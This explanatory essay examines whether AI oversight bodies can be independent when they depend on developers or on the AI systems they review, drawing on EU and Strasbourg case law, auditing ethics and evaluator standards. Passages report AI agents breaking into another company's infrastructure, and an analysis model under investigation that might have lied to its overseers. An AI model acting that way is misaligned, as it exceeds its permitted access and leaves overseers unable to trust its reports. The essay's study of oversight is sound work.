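# Independence of AI oversight bodies that depend on what they review

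## What independence means for a reviewer that needs what it reviews

An oversight body examines an organisation, or something the organisation runs, and tells others what it found. Courts, financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do this, and in recent years a small but growing number of bodies have begun doing it for artificial intelligence. Outsiders rely on such a body because they believe it is independent of what it examines. But it often needs something from the organisation under review, such as evidence, money, computers or permission to enter. People who study oversight disagree about how much a body can depend on what it reviews and still be independent.

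Suppose a public authority must decide each year whether an AI system, built and run by a company, may stay in use. Over the years, the authority has also started using the system in its own offices, where it guards the networks against intruders and summarizes the logs, the automatic records of what each machine and program has done. The logs are far too long for the staff to read, so when the renewal comes up, the officials learn what the system did last year largely from the system itself. If they refuse to renew, the authority loses its network protection and its log summaries on the same day.

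The authority in this hypothetical case is the *reviewer*, a body that examines a system or organisation and reports on it, approves it or refuses it. The company is the *reviewed party* and the AI system is the *system under review*. An *adverse finding* is a conclusion that the company does not want the authority to reach or publish. The authority also has a *dependence* on the system, meaning that the system meets a need the authority could not soon meet elsewhere. An office that uses the system to read logs but could buy a replacement next week does not depend on it.

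### Separation on paper and freedom to judge

Most rules about independence deal with *structural independence*, the formal separation that depends on who appoints, pays, houses and can dismiss the reviewer. *Substantive independence* is the reviewer's actual ability to form its own judgement, publish it, and act on it when it is unwelcome. Anyone can check structural independence by reading the statutes and contracts, but substantive independence is harder to observe because a reviewer that never reaches an adverse finding may have lost the ability to do so or may have had nothing adverse to find.

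*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what independence requires in substance. An evaluator must be able to judge and speak without undue influence from the system's developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing it. It must also be able in practice to run and repeat tests, and have enough continuity to keep going. The paper treats each condition as necessary, since an evaluator that can publish freely may have precarious access to computing, while one that owns plenty of computers may face limits on what it can say.

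Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had structural but not substantive independence. It was a separate firm, but it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. A less dramatic example is a 2025 test of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute is a national body, separate from the developers. Its researchers wrote test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya may or may not have been able to repeat the tests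 alone, but the evaluation it took part in ran on infrastructure that others controlled.

A reviewer can also find fault with a company it depends on. In a report of February 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the argument with the help of non-public material from Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR nonetheless found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The example is imperfect because METR is a separate organisation whose standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments, but it did lack guaranteed access to the evidence. Kalkar,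 Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation of AI currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

Reviewers with similar formal status can have very different powers. METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are both non-profits outside Anthropic. Under the access tiers Anthropic announced in October 2026, SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish. METR can publish without approval, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

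### Who reviews AI

Four kinds of AI reviewer come up repeatedly.

- Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models and company practices by agreement with the companies; the four developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opened their most capable internal models to it and approved which non-public information it could disclose.
- Government institutes test models for the state, among them the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, as Tech Policy Press points out, works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.
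- Paid auditors work for a fee, as the consultancy Accenture will for Anthropic, which already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- Company boards and trusts, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, oversee a developer from within its own governance.

Outside evaluators increasingly work through *embedded assessments*, which give them employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The terms of these assessments vary widely. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, it in many cases kept the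 right to approve each member of their teams and to choose which staff they could speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers that this fell short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

### Five things a reviewer may need

*Technical interpretation* means turning logs, code, model behaviour or test results into a statement that a decision-maker can use. A reviewer that leaves this work to the party or system it is reviewing may never see an important fact, or may see it in a form that makes it look harmless. Michigan's state auditor faced a crude form of this problem when it examined the state's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside software firm to answer requests for data. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency did not supply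 credible, complete and timely data, which impeded the audits.

Framing is harder to detect than a missing file. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "uncertainty laundering" to describe turning weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows how uncertain the output was. A tidy summary of a year's logs could easily be such a document. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add a condition that applies to any reviewer: auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened.

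A reviewer has a *security* dependence when it needs the reviewed party or the system to keep its networks or data safe, and the pressure comes from the threat of losing that protection. In the renewal case, officials who voted against renewal would be removing their own defences. Evaluators today face a milder form, because a developer will show its most sensitive systems only under its own security controls. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that one measure under discussion in October 2026 was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. Staff may well say less to an evaluator when one of their colleagues is present.

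*Funding* can give a reviewer a reason to be lenient, since satisfied clients come back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency would go to another, and they see the same incentive wherever AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

*Infrastructure* means the computers, model access, software and premises that a review runs on. Whoever supplies them can withdraw them, so a reviewer may soften a finding to protect its future access. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that people who rely on industry's infrastructure feel this pressure even without explicit censorship. Their study covered twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who decided what to test and who controlled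 the computers, data, money and model access. Evaluators who controlled only the design of the tests never reached more than partial independence.

The fifth need is *political legitimacy*, a public mandate and enough support to keep it. If that support depends on the reviewed party's cooperation or the system's popularity, an adverse finding puts the mandate at risk and a mild one earns goodwill. A government institute that tests models under voluntary agreements faces this risk because an offended developer could withdraw.

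### Depending on a company and depending on its AI

Any of these needs can make a reviewer depend on a company, an AI system, or both. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they relied on.

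The investigators needed permission and material from OpenAI, which defined the dates in scope and could redact non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators also wrote that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

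The investigators also relied on an AI system because there was so much evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them very long, and gave much of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to defer substantially to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR noticed no specific lie in the analysis but wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied or been deliberately misleading.

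Pressure from a company works through people's interests. Someone at OpenAI decides what to redact, and someone at the reviewer thinks about whether OpenAI will invite METR back. An AI system, however, can mislead a reviewer even when nobody involved wants it to. METR found that its analysis agents made plain errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. A company can therefore pass on a false summary in good faith. The two problems also need different remedies. Using another developer's model to read the transcripts would have ended the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol but left OpenAI's right to redact unchanged.

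### Reporting, judging and authorising

The reviewer's task also affects how much a dependence matters. The reviewer may report facts, such as a monitoring tool's failure to catch certain attacks. It may judge risk by saying whether those facts amount to a danger that people should accept. Or it may grant or withhold *authorisation*, which is permission to use a system or keep using it, given by a body with the right to refuse.

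*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between risk analysis, which gathers information about how likely and how severe a harm would be, and risk evaluation, which compares the result with criteria fixed beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It treats the decision to deploy as a separate topic within evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues want different bodies to do these jobs. In their scheme, an evaluator's findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers or buyers decide what to do about them. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report fits this pattern, because METR judged the company's argument inadequate but had no power to take the model out of use.

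A body that reports an unwelcome fact may lose access, money or friends. A body that refuses authorisation also takes the system away from everyone who relies on it, so it has to weigh everything that would be lost, whoever bears the loss. In the renewal case, this includes the authority's own defences. Officials with perfect information and complete freedom to speak might still renew because they think a year without the system would be worse than a year with a system they distrust. An outsider who sees only the renewal cannot tell whether the officials found the system safe or thought refusal would do too much harm.

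There are four main views of what makes a reviewer independent when it depends on what it reviews. The first is that lawmakers have to build independence into law and organisation. The second is that a reviewer shows its independence by what it can do and does. The third is that access and expertise justify the dependence. The fourth is that a reviewer's approval counts only if it could bear the consequences of refusing.

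They differ on whether a separate legal mandate produces independent decisions, and whether a reviewer can check explanations that come from the system under review. They also differ on whether it matters who supplies the reviewer's money, computers and premises, and whether reviewers refuse when refusing would hurt them.

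## The view that independence must be built into law and organisation

Substantive independence is hard to observe because nobody can see into a reviewer's mind, but outsiders can see who has the power to dismiss a reviewer, stop its pay or lock it out of the building. People who want independence built into law and organisation therefore argue that lawmakers should take those powers away from anyone with a stake in the result, and do so before there is a finding to dispute.

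*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) explains why relying on reputation instead of legal and organisational rules often fails with auditors and credit rating agencies. In theory, a reviewer with many clients gains little by covering for one of them and loses a lot if word gets out. But the market may never learn of a reviewer's mistake, one client's fees can matter more to the reviewer than its reputation with everyone else, and some firms profit from being known as accommodating. AI reviewers seem at least as exposed to these problems, since they have few possible clients and much of their evidence is confidential.

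Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on the idea from democratic theory that citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because its constitution assumes that officials will sometimes fail. The people who oversee AI systems may also lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux would design their jobs on that assumption, with mandates that expire, collective decisions and review by courts.

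### What "complete independence" means in EU law

A 1995 EU directive required each member state to have authorities that supervise the use of personal data and act "with complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what those words required. In the German *Länder*, or federal states, the authorities that supervised private companies were subject to "state scrutiny", which let the state government influence their decisions or cancel and replace them. Germany argued that this was acceptable because the authorities were independent of the companies they supervised, and the scrutiny was only the administration checking its own work.

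The judges accepted that the state governments aimed only to keep the authorities within the law, but still ruled against Germany. They pointed out that a state government might have its own reasons to be lenient with a company. It might be the company's partner or customer, want to use its databases for tax collection or policing, or value what it does for the regional economy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union then held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough to hinder the authorities' independence. One reason was the danger of "prior compliance", in which an authority that knows how the government tends to treat its decisions may start writing decisions that the government will leave alone. Anyone looking for interference would find none, because the government would not have given an order or overturned a decision. The Court's other reason was that such authorities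 must stay above any suspicion of partiality.

Germany also objected on democratic grounds, because ministers who answer to parliament would lose control over officials with power over citizens. The judges replied that parliament could still appoint the authorities' heads, define their powers and require reports from them, and that courts could still review their decisions. An independent reviewer can therefore be accountable to others for its work without letting any of them take part in a particular decision.

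The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012) went further. Austrian law already said that the members of the country's data protection commission took instructions from nobody. The judges called this essential but insufficient, because it left room for indirect influence:

- The member who ran the commission from day to day was a federal official. A superior in the civil service assessed that official's work with a view to promotion, which the judges thought could also lead to prior compliance.
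- The commission's staff were officials of the Federal Chancellery, which the commission itself had to supervise.
- The Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about every aspect of the commission's work at any time.

The point about staff is the most relevant to AI. The commission's members had other jobs, so they relied heavily on the office. Austria argued that the staff only carried out the commission's decisions, but the judges rejected this. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when the developer's employees select and explain the evidence, because the evaluator then signs a conclusion that the reviewed party's employees did much to prepare.

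The judges did allow some dependence, though. Austria could keep the commission's budget under a ministry, provided that the way it supplied staff and equipment did not stop the commission from acting independently. The judges objected to the power that a supplier might gain over decisions. In a later case against Hungary, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) applied the same reasoning to dismissal. If a government could force an authority out before the end of its term, the authority might comply in advance to stay in office.

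These rulings do not bind a private AI evaluator, because they interpret one phrase in data protection law and rely on the authorities' role as guardians of a fundamental right. The judges also described prior compliance as a possibility and did not measure how often it happens.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to such a power even if it never changes anyone's behaviour. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is still unfree, because the slave needs the master's permission for everything, and so freedom must require more than the absence of interference. In Pettit's terms, one person *dominates* another when the first can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at will and without having to consider the other's interests.

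Pettit later argued that if freedom were only the absence of interference, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters. That seems absurd, since people who gain permission through flattery have adapted to someone's power over them without escaping it.

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to its systems but can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. It never does, and the evaluator publishes some harsh reports. On Pettit's account the evaluator is still unfree, because each report appears only because the company continues to allow access. Real evaluators are close to this position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors' access to future models depends on staying on cooperative terms with developers, and METR's investigators at OpenAI were aware of something similar as they wrote. The argument about flattery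 also gives some reason for caution when an evaluator and a developer both praise their working relationship.

Pettit objects to arbitrary power, so a company need not lose every right to withhold information. Kalkar and colleagues would require a company that objects to an information request to propose an alternative, and an outside arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides could not agree. An evaluator that still lacked what it needed could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under either rule, a company could still withhold information but could not expect a clean report as a result.

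Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and some other philosophers reply to Pettit that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. By that standard, a developer that would face a scandal if it threw out an evaluator does little to reduce the evaluator's freedom. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect because an evaluator can walk away, and one with its own funds and several developers to study loses less by leaving than a firm with a single client. These are fair points about the evaluator's freedom, but they are less help to outsiders, who would have to guess how likely the developer was to use its power and how much the evaluator feared it.

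### Bias that reviewers do not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that financial auditors are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". An auditor who would like a client to pass tends to accept reassuring explanations quickly and question awkward ones at length, and each step feels like ordinary professional judgement. Good character is then a poor safeguard, because even an honest auditor cannot resist a temptation they do not notice.

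Some experimental evidence supports this view. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments, because the two agreed, whereas someone knowingly misreporting to help a client should have been less biased in private.

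*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested the idea by giving a hypothetical scenario to eighty experienced auditors from international accounting firms. The auditors were reluctant to issue a qualified opinion, which warns investors of a problem, because they feared pushing the client into bankruptcy. The study describes this reluctance as unintentional, but an auditor might hesitate consciously, since a public warning really can bankrupt a struggling company. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Neither study measures how large the effect is in real audits, where auditors also face lawsuits and inspections.

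The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the audit industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect a profitable arrangement.

If the bias is mostly unconscious, some popular remedies look weak. According to a summary by James R. Martin, an earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that people cannot rid themselves of such biases by trying. Disclosing a conflict does not help investors much, because they do not know how far to discount the audit, and it could even make the auditor more biased. Stricter accounting standards would also do little, since even a small amount of ambiguity leaves room for bias. AI evaluation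 involves far more ambiguity than that. An evaluator must often decide whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor, and there is no settled standard for deciding.

### Reliance across a whole field

A rule against owning a client's shares addresses a conflict of interest for an individual auditor, but Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, was concerned with AI research as a whole. Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade owed little to scientific breakthroughs and came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies controlled. Researchers who want to study such systems therefore need what the companies own, which gives the companies influence over what academics work on and what the public learns about AI. Whittaker compared this with the military's past influence on research, and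 wrote that it puts critical researchers inside and outside universities in a "treacherous position".

This is prior compliance at an earlier stage. A cautious researcher may never design a study that would annoy the company supplying the computers, so there is no softened report for anyone to discover later. That makes it hard to say how often this happens, and Whittaker's essay explains how the influence works without measuring it. If the argument is right, though, rules on independence have to cover computers and model access as well as salaries and shareholdings.

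### Independence rules for AI auditors

Several 2026 proposals turn this reasoning into rules. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. They say individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company they audit. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and people who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period. Contracts should follow standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for the most convenient auditor.

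Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend on any one client for a material share of their revenue. In other fields the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that earned all its fees from auditing leading AI developers would need at least seven clients, paying equally, to keep each under 15%, and there may not be that many such developers. They acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

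Kalkar and colleagues say that an evaluator's payment should not depend on the result, but they do not think this is enough, because the evaluator may still believe that the next contract depends on it. They would therefore take the choice of evaluator away from the company. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign them and pay them from a common fund. A company could object that its assigned evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick another. Evaluators could not sell advice on fixing the problems they found.

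Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove members of its board, to make it harder for any one government to capture, and many of the members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

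Langenbucher's model for AI auditors is the *notified body* in European product law, an organisation that an EU member state has approved to check certain products, such as medical devices, against legal requirements before they go on sale. AI auditors would have to meet similar accreditation and independence requirements. Langenbucher would also add something like an audit committee, where the auditor and the client would meet, to help lawyers and engineers understand one another. Langenbucher rejects strict liability, which would make auditors pay for failures even when they had not been careless, as unsuitable for AI, so requirements that apply in advance matter more.

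American states have started to legislate, with mixed results. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by people who are "financially independent" of them, but does not specify who decides which auditors qualify. California's law of September 2026 gives a state agency the job of recognising independent evaluators, but does not require any developer to use one.

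### Hidden reliance and scarce experts

One objection is that separation on paper can hide real reliance. Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves want more structure, point out that if developers' priorities shape the questions, access and methods, evaluators can look formally independent while working largely on developers' terms. Supporters of structural rules can answer that this only shows the rules did not go far enough. Austria's commission also looked independent on paper, and the judges responded by examining its organisation more closely, looking at who wrote the staff's appraisals and who was entitled to what information.

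That answer works well for pressure from people but less well for reliance on an AI system. In the renewal case from the previous section, lawmakers could give the officials secure terms and a protected budget, move the power to dismiss them to another office, and ban them from any dealings with the company. The officials would still learn what the AI system did last year from the system's own summaries, because legislation cannot make them able to read the logs.

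The European model has a gap here. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider whose system they assess, of anyone else with an economic interest in it, and of the provider's competitors. It still allows them to use an assessed system that is necessary for their own operations. Product law has long contained such exceptions, and they are harmless when a lift inspector also uses the lifts. An authority assessing an AI system that it needs to defend its own networks is in a different position, but the rule would seem to permit that too. Whether even complete legal separation leads to tougher decisions is an empirical question.

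Another objection is that strict separation leaves too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations evaluating the safety of the most capable AI employed only a few hundred people full time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Many experts hold shares in the leading developers and may be unable to sell them quickly if the company is private. Because excluding all these experts could leave too few competent auditors, Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company under audit. Others on the team could hold shares if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task.

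This is a sensible way to staff an audit next year, but it fits badly with the argument about unconscious bias. It relies on disclosure for the people who may do much of the technical interpretation, and ambiguous results leave the most room for bias in that work. Brundage and colleagues see a related danger that a lead auditor might serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They think requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help, and cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

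Selling the shares would not remove every tie. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' employees often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. They propose bringing in specialists from other fields and people with experience of the places where AI is used. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, though either approach would take time.

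Strict independence rules could reduce the amount of review. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to get independent external evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that this applies only to the extent that the companies can find qualified assessors. If regulators disqualified everyone with recent ties to the industry, a company could more easily say that it had looked for a qualified assessor and found none.

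## The view that independence is shown by what a reviewer can do and does

If strict rules on separation would disqualify many of the people able to do the work, it matters whether reviewers who fail those rules can still do it well. Some judges, accountants and AI evaluators think they can. They would assess independence case by case, asking whether the reviewer could have reached and published an adverse finding.

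People who hold this view start from the fact that few reviewers have no ties to what they review. Prosecutors who investigate the police get much of their evidence from the police, and companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. AI evaluators face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Even METR, which takes no payment, needs access from developers and has used free credits from OpenAI. A test that failed every reviewer with a tie would fail nearly all of them and would not help anyone tell good reviewers from bad ones.

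### Investigating deaths that involve the state

The most developed test of this kind comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU court that decided the data protection cases. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the Strasbourg judges have long held that it also obliges states to investigate when their agents may be responsible for a death. The investigators must have no hierarchical or institutional connection to the people implicated, and they must also have what the judges call "practical independence".

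*Ergi v Turkey* (1998) shows why formal separation is not enough. Havva Ergi died from a gunshot in 1993, when security forces set up an ambush near a village in south-eastern Turkey. The prosecutor who investigated her death did not belong to the gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural areas and had taken part in the operation, but relied heavily on the gendarmes' incident report, which blamed Kurdish militants. The Court found the investigation inadequate, and later judgments cite it as an example of an investigation that lacked practical independence. By the same reasoning, the officials in the renewal case would lack practical independence if they simply accepted the AI system's summary of its own year, however well the law protected their jobs.

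In *Ramsahai v the Netherlands* (2007), an Amsterdam police officer had shot dead a man who had stolen a scooter at gunpoint. A national investigation department took over the case fifteen and a half hours later. Until then, the officer's own force had examined the scene, searched door to door for witnesses and questioned some of them. The Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears the Court's most important cases, held that this breached Article 2 even though independent investigators had taken over. The judges also criticised the authorities for waiting nearly three days to question the two officers involved and for not keeping them apart before then. Nobody had suggested that the officers had coordinated their stories, but the judges considered the failure to guard against this a serious shortcoming in itself.

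They were less concerned about the prosecutor who supervised the investigation and also worked regularly with the officers' station. They said that a prosecutor with no connection to that force would have been better, but that prosecutors inevitably rely on the police for information and support. In this case a chief prosecutor had final responsibility, and an independent court could review the decision not to prosecute. They may have treated the prosecutor differently because someone could still correct a prosecutor's mistake, whereas nobody could examine the scene afresh after the first night. AI incidents raise the same problem when a developer's staff choose which logs to keep before any outsider arrives.

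The Grand Chamber set out its approach most fully in *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v Turkey* (2015). Cihan Tunç, a sergeant doing military service, died from a gunshot in 2004 while guarding an oil company's site. A military prosecutor investigated and decided not to prosecute. When the family objected, a military tribunal ordered further investigation and then upheld the decision. Two of the tribunal's members were military judges, but the third was a serving officer subject to military discipline. A smaller panel of the Strasbourg court had found a violation for that reason, although it accepted that the investigation was thorough.

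The Grand Chamber disagreed by twelve votes to five. It held that investigators do not need absolute independence, only enough independence from the people and structures whose responsibility is in question, and that judges must assess this on all the facts of the case. Drawing on earlier judgments, it listed circumstances that had counted against investigators:

- They were themselves potential suspects.
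- They were direct colleagues of people who were under investigation or likely to be.
- They were in the same chain of command as the potential suspects.
- Their conduct suggested a lack of independence. They might have skipped obvious steps, ignored a line of inquiry that plainly needed following, given too much weight to the suspects' statements, or let the case drift.

The tribunal had a weak formal position, but its members had no direct ties to the main potential suspect, and it had sent the case back for more work when the family asked. The Grand Chamber found nothing in the tribunal's conduct that pointed to bias.

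Under this approach, the judges treat independence as one of several things that make an investigation effective, along with adequate steps, promptness and the family's involvement. Doubts about an investigator's formal position do not settle the case, but they lead the judges to scrutinize the investigation more strictly for signs that a formal tie affected it. If the judges find none, rejecting a thorough investigation would not help the family learn more about how their relative died.

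This looks very different from the "complete independence" cases, where the EU judges treated the mere risk of influence as enough. The difference may be partly because the EU judges were considering permanent authorities that would make many decisions, and nobody could have checked each one for signs of pressure. The Strasbourg judges were reviewing a single finished investigation and could read the file.

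### How accountants deal with threats

Accountants try to make a similar judgement before the work begins. The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had suffered.

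The code names five kinds of threat, all of which could affect AI evaluators too:

- *Self-interest* is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the auditor. An evaluator hoping for a job at the developer would be one example.
- *Self-review* arises when auditors have to judge work they helped to produce. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, contributed to the company's safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote an outside evaluation that covered the same model.
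- *Advocacy* means promoting a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers, for example by helping to sell its shares.
- *Familiarity* comes from a long or close relationship that makes the auditor too sympathetic.
- *Intimidation* covers actual or perceived pressure, such as a hint that a critical report would be the evaluator's last.

When accountants identify a threat, they judge how serious it is. If a reasonable and informed outsider would not find it acceptable, they must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. For example, they might ask a colleague outside the team to review the audit, or reassign someone who knows the client's managers too well.

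The code leaves some matters to judgement but sets fixed rules for others. Auditors may not hold a direct financial interest in an audit client, and nobody married to one of the client's directors may join the audit team. If fees from a listed company exceed 15% of an audit firm's total for two years running, an outside accountant must review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. If the fees stay above 15% for five years, the firm must normally give up the client.

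AI evaluators might do badly under these rules. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR as an organisation would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the accountants' method, this is a familiarity threat, which METR could reduce by keeping particular people off particular reviews. But if most staff at a small organisation have such ties, it may have nobody to replace them.

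### AEF-1, a standard for a single AI evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard with a checklist. It applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation could meet it in one evaluation and fall short in the next. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

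The condition on *access*, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, is that evaluators must at least be able to put any query they like to the model, and ideally they would also see its internal workings. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by testing versions as close as possible to the one the company will release. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards. If SecureBio's access was too limited to judge something important, it has to say so in its public report.

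*Resources* means computing power and time. Evaluators need enough computing power to repeat tests and investigate unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough. Otherwise, a developer could grant generous access two days before a launch and still avoid most unwelcome findings.

Evaluators must also have *analytic autonomy* over the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of the results. SecureBio lets developers see a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but it does not let them redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

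The *transparency* condition requires evaluators to describe their methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. SecureBio publishes which tests it ran, the settings and model versions it used, and how long it had access. When it withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and it includes the condition that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators can still be paid. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never lets the money depend on the results.

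Like the Strasbourg test, AEF-1 looks at one piece of work, but the evaluators fill in the checklist themselves instead of a judge examining the file. A lot therefore depends on the questions, several of which Bak-Coleman thinks are too narrow. One is whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered "No" to simultaneous employment in its published disclosures. That was accurate, since the evaluator was not yet employed there, but a reader who saw only the "No" would have missed the most obvious self-interest threat in the review.

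The question also leaves out recent jobs. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, whereas the checklist omitted that a contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company. AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a company's competitor from controlling its evaluator. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor the following year. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

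AEF-1 is also less useful to evaluators who have no access. Adan and colleagues note that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing, while their framework, PAAI, starts from whether evaluators can get that access.

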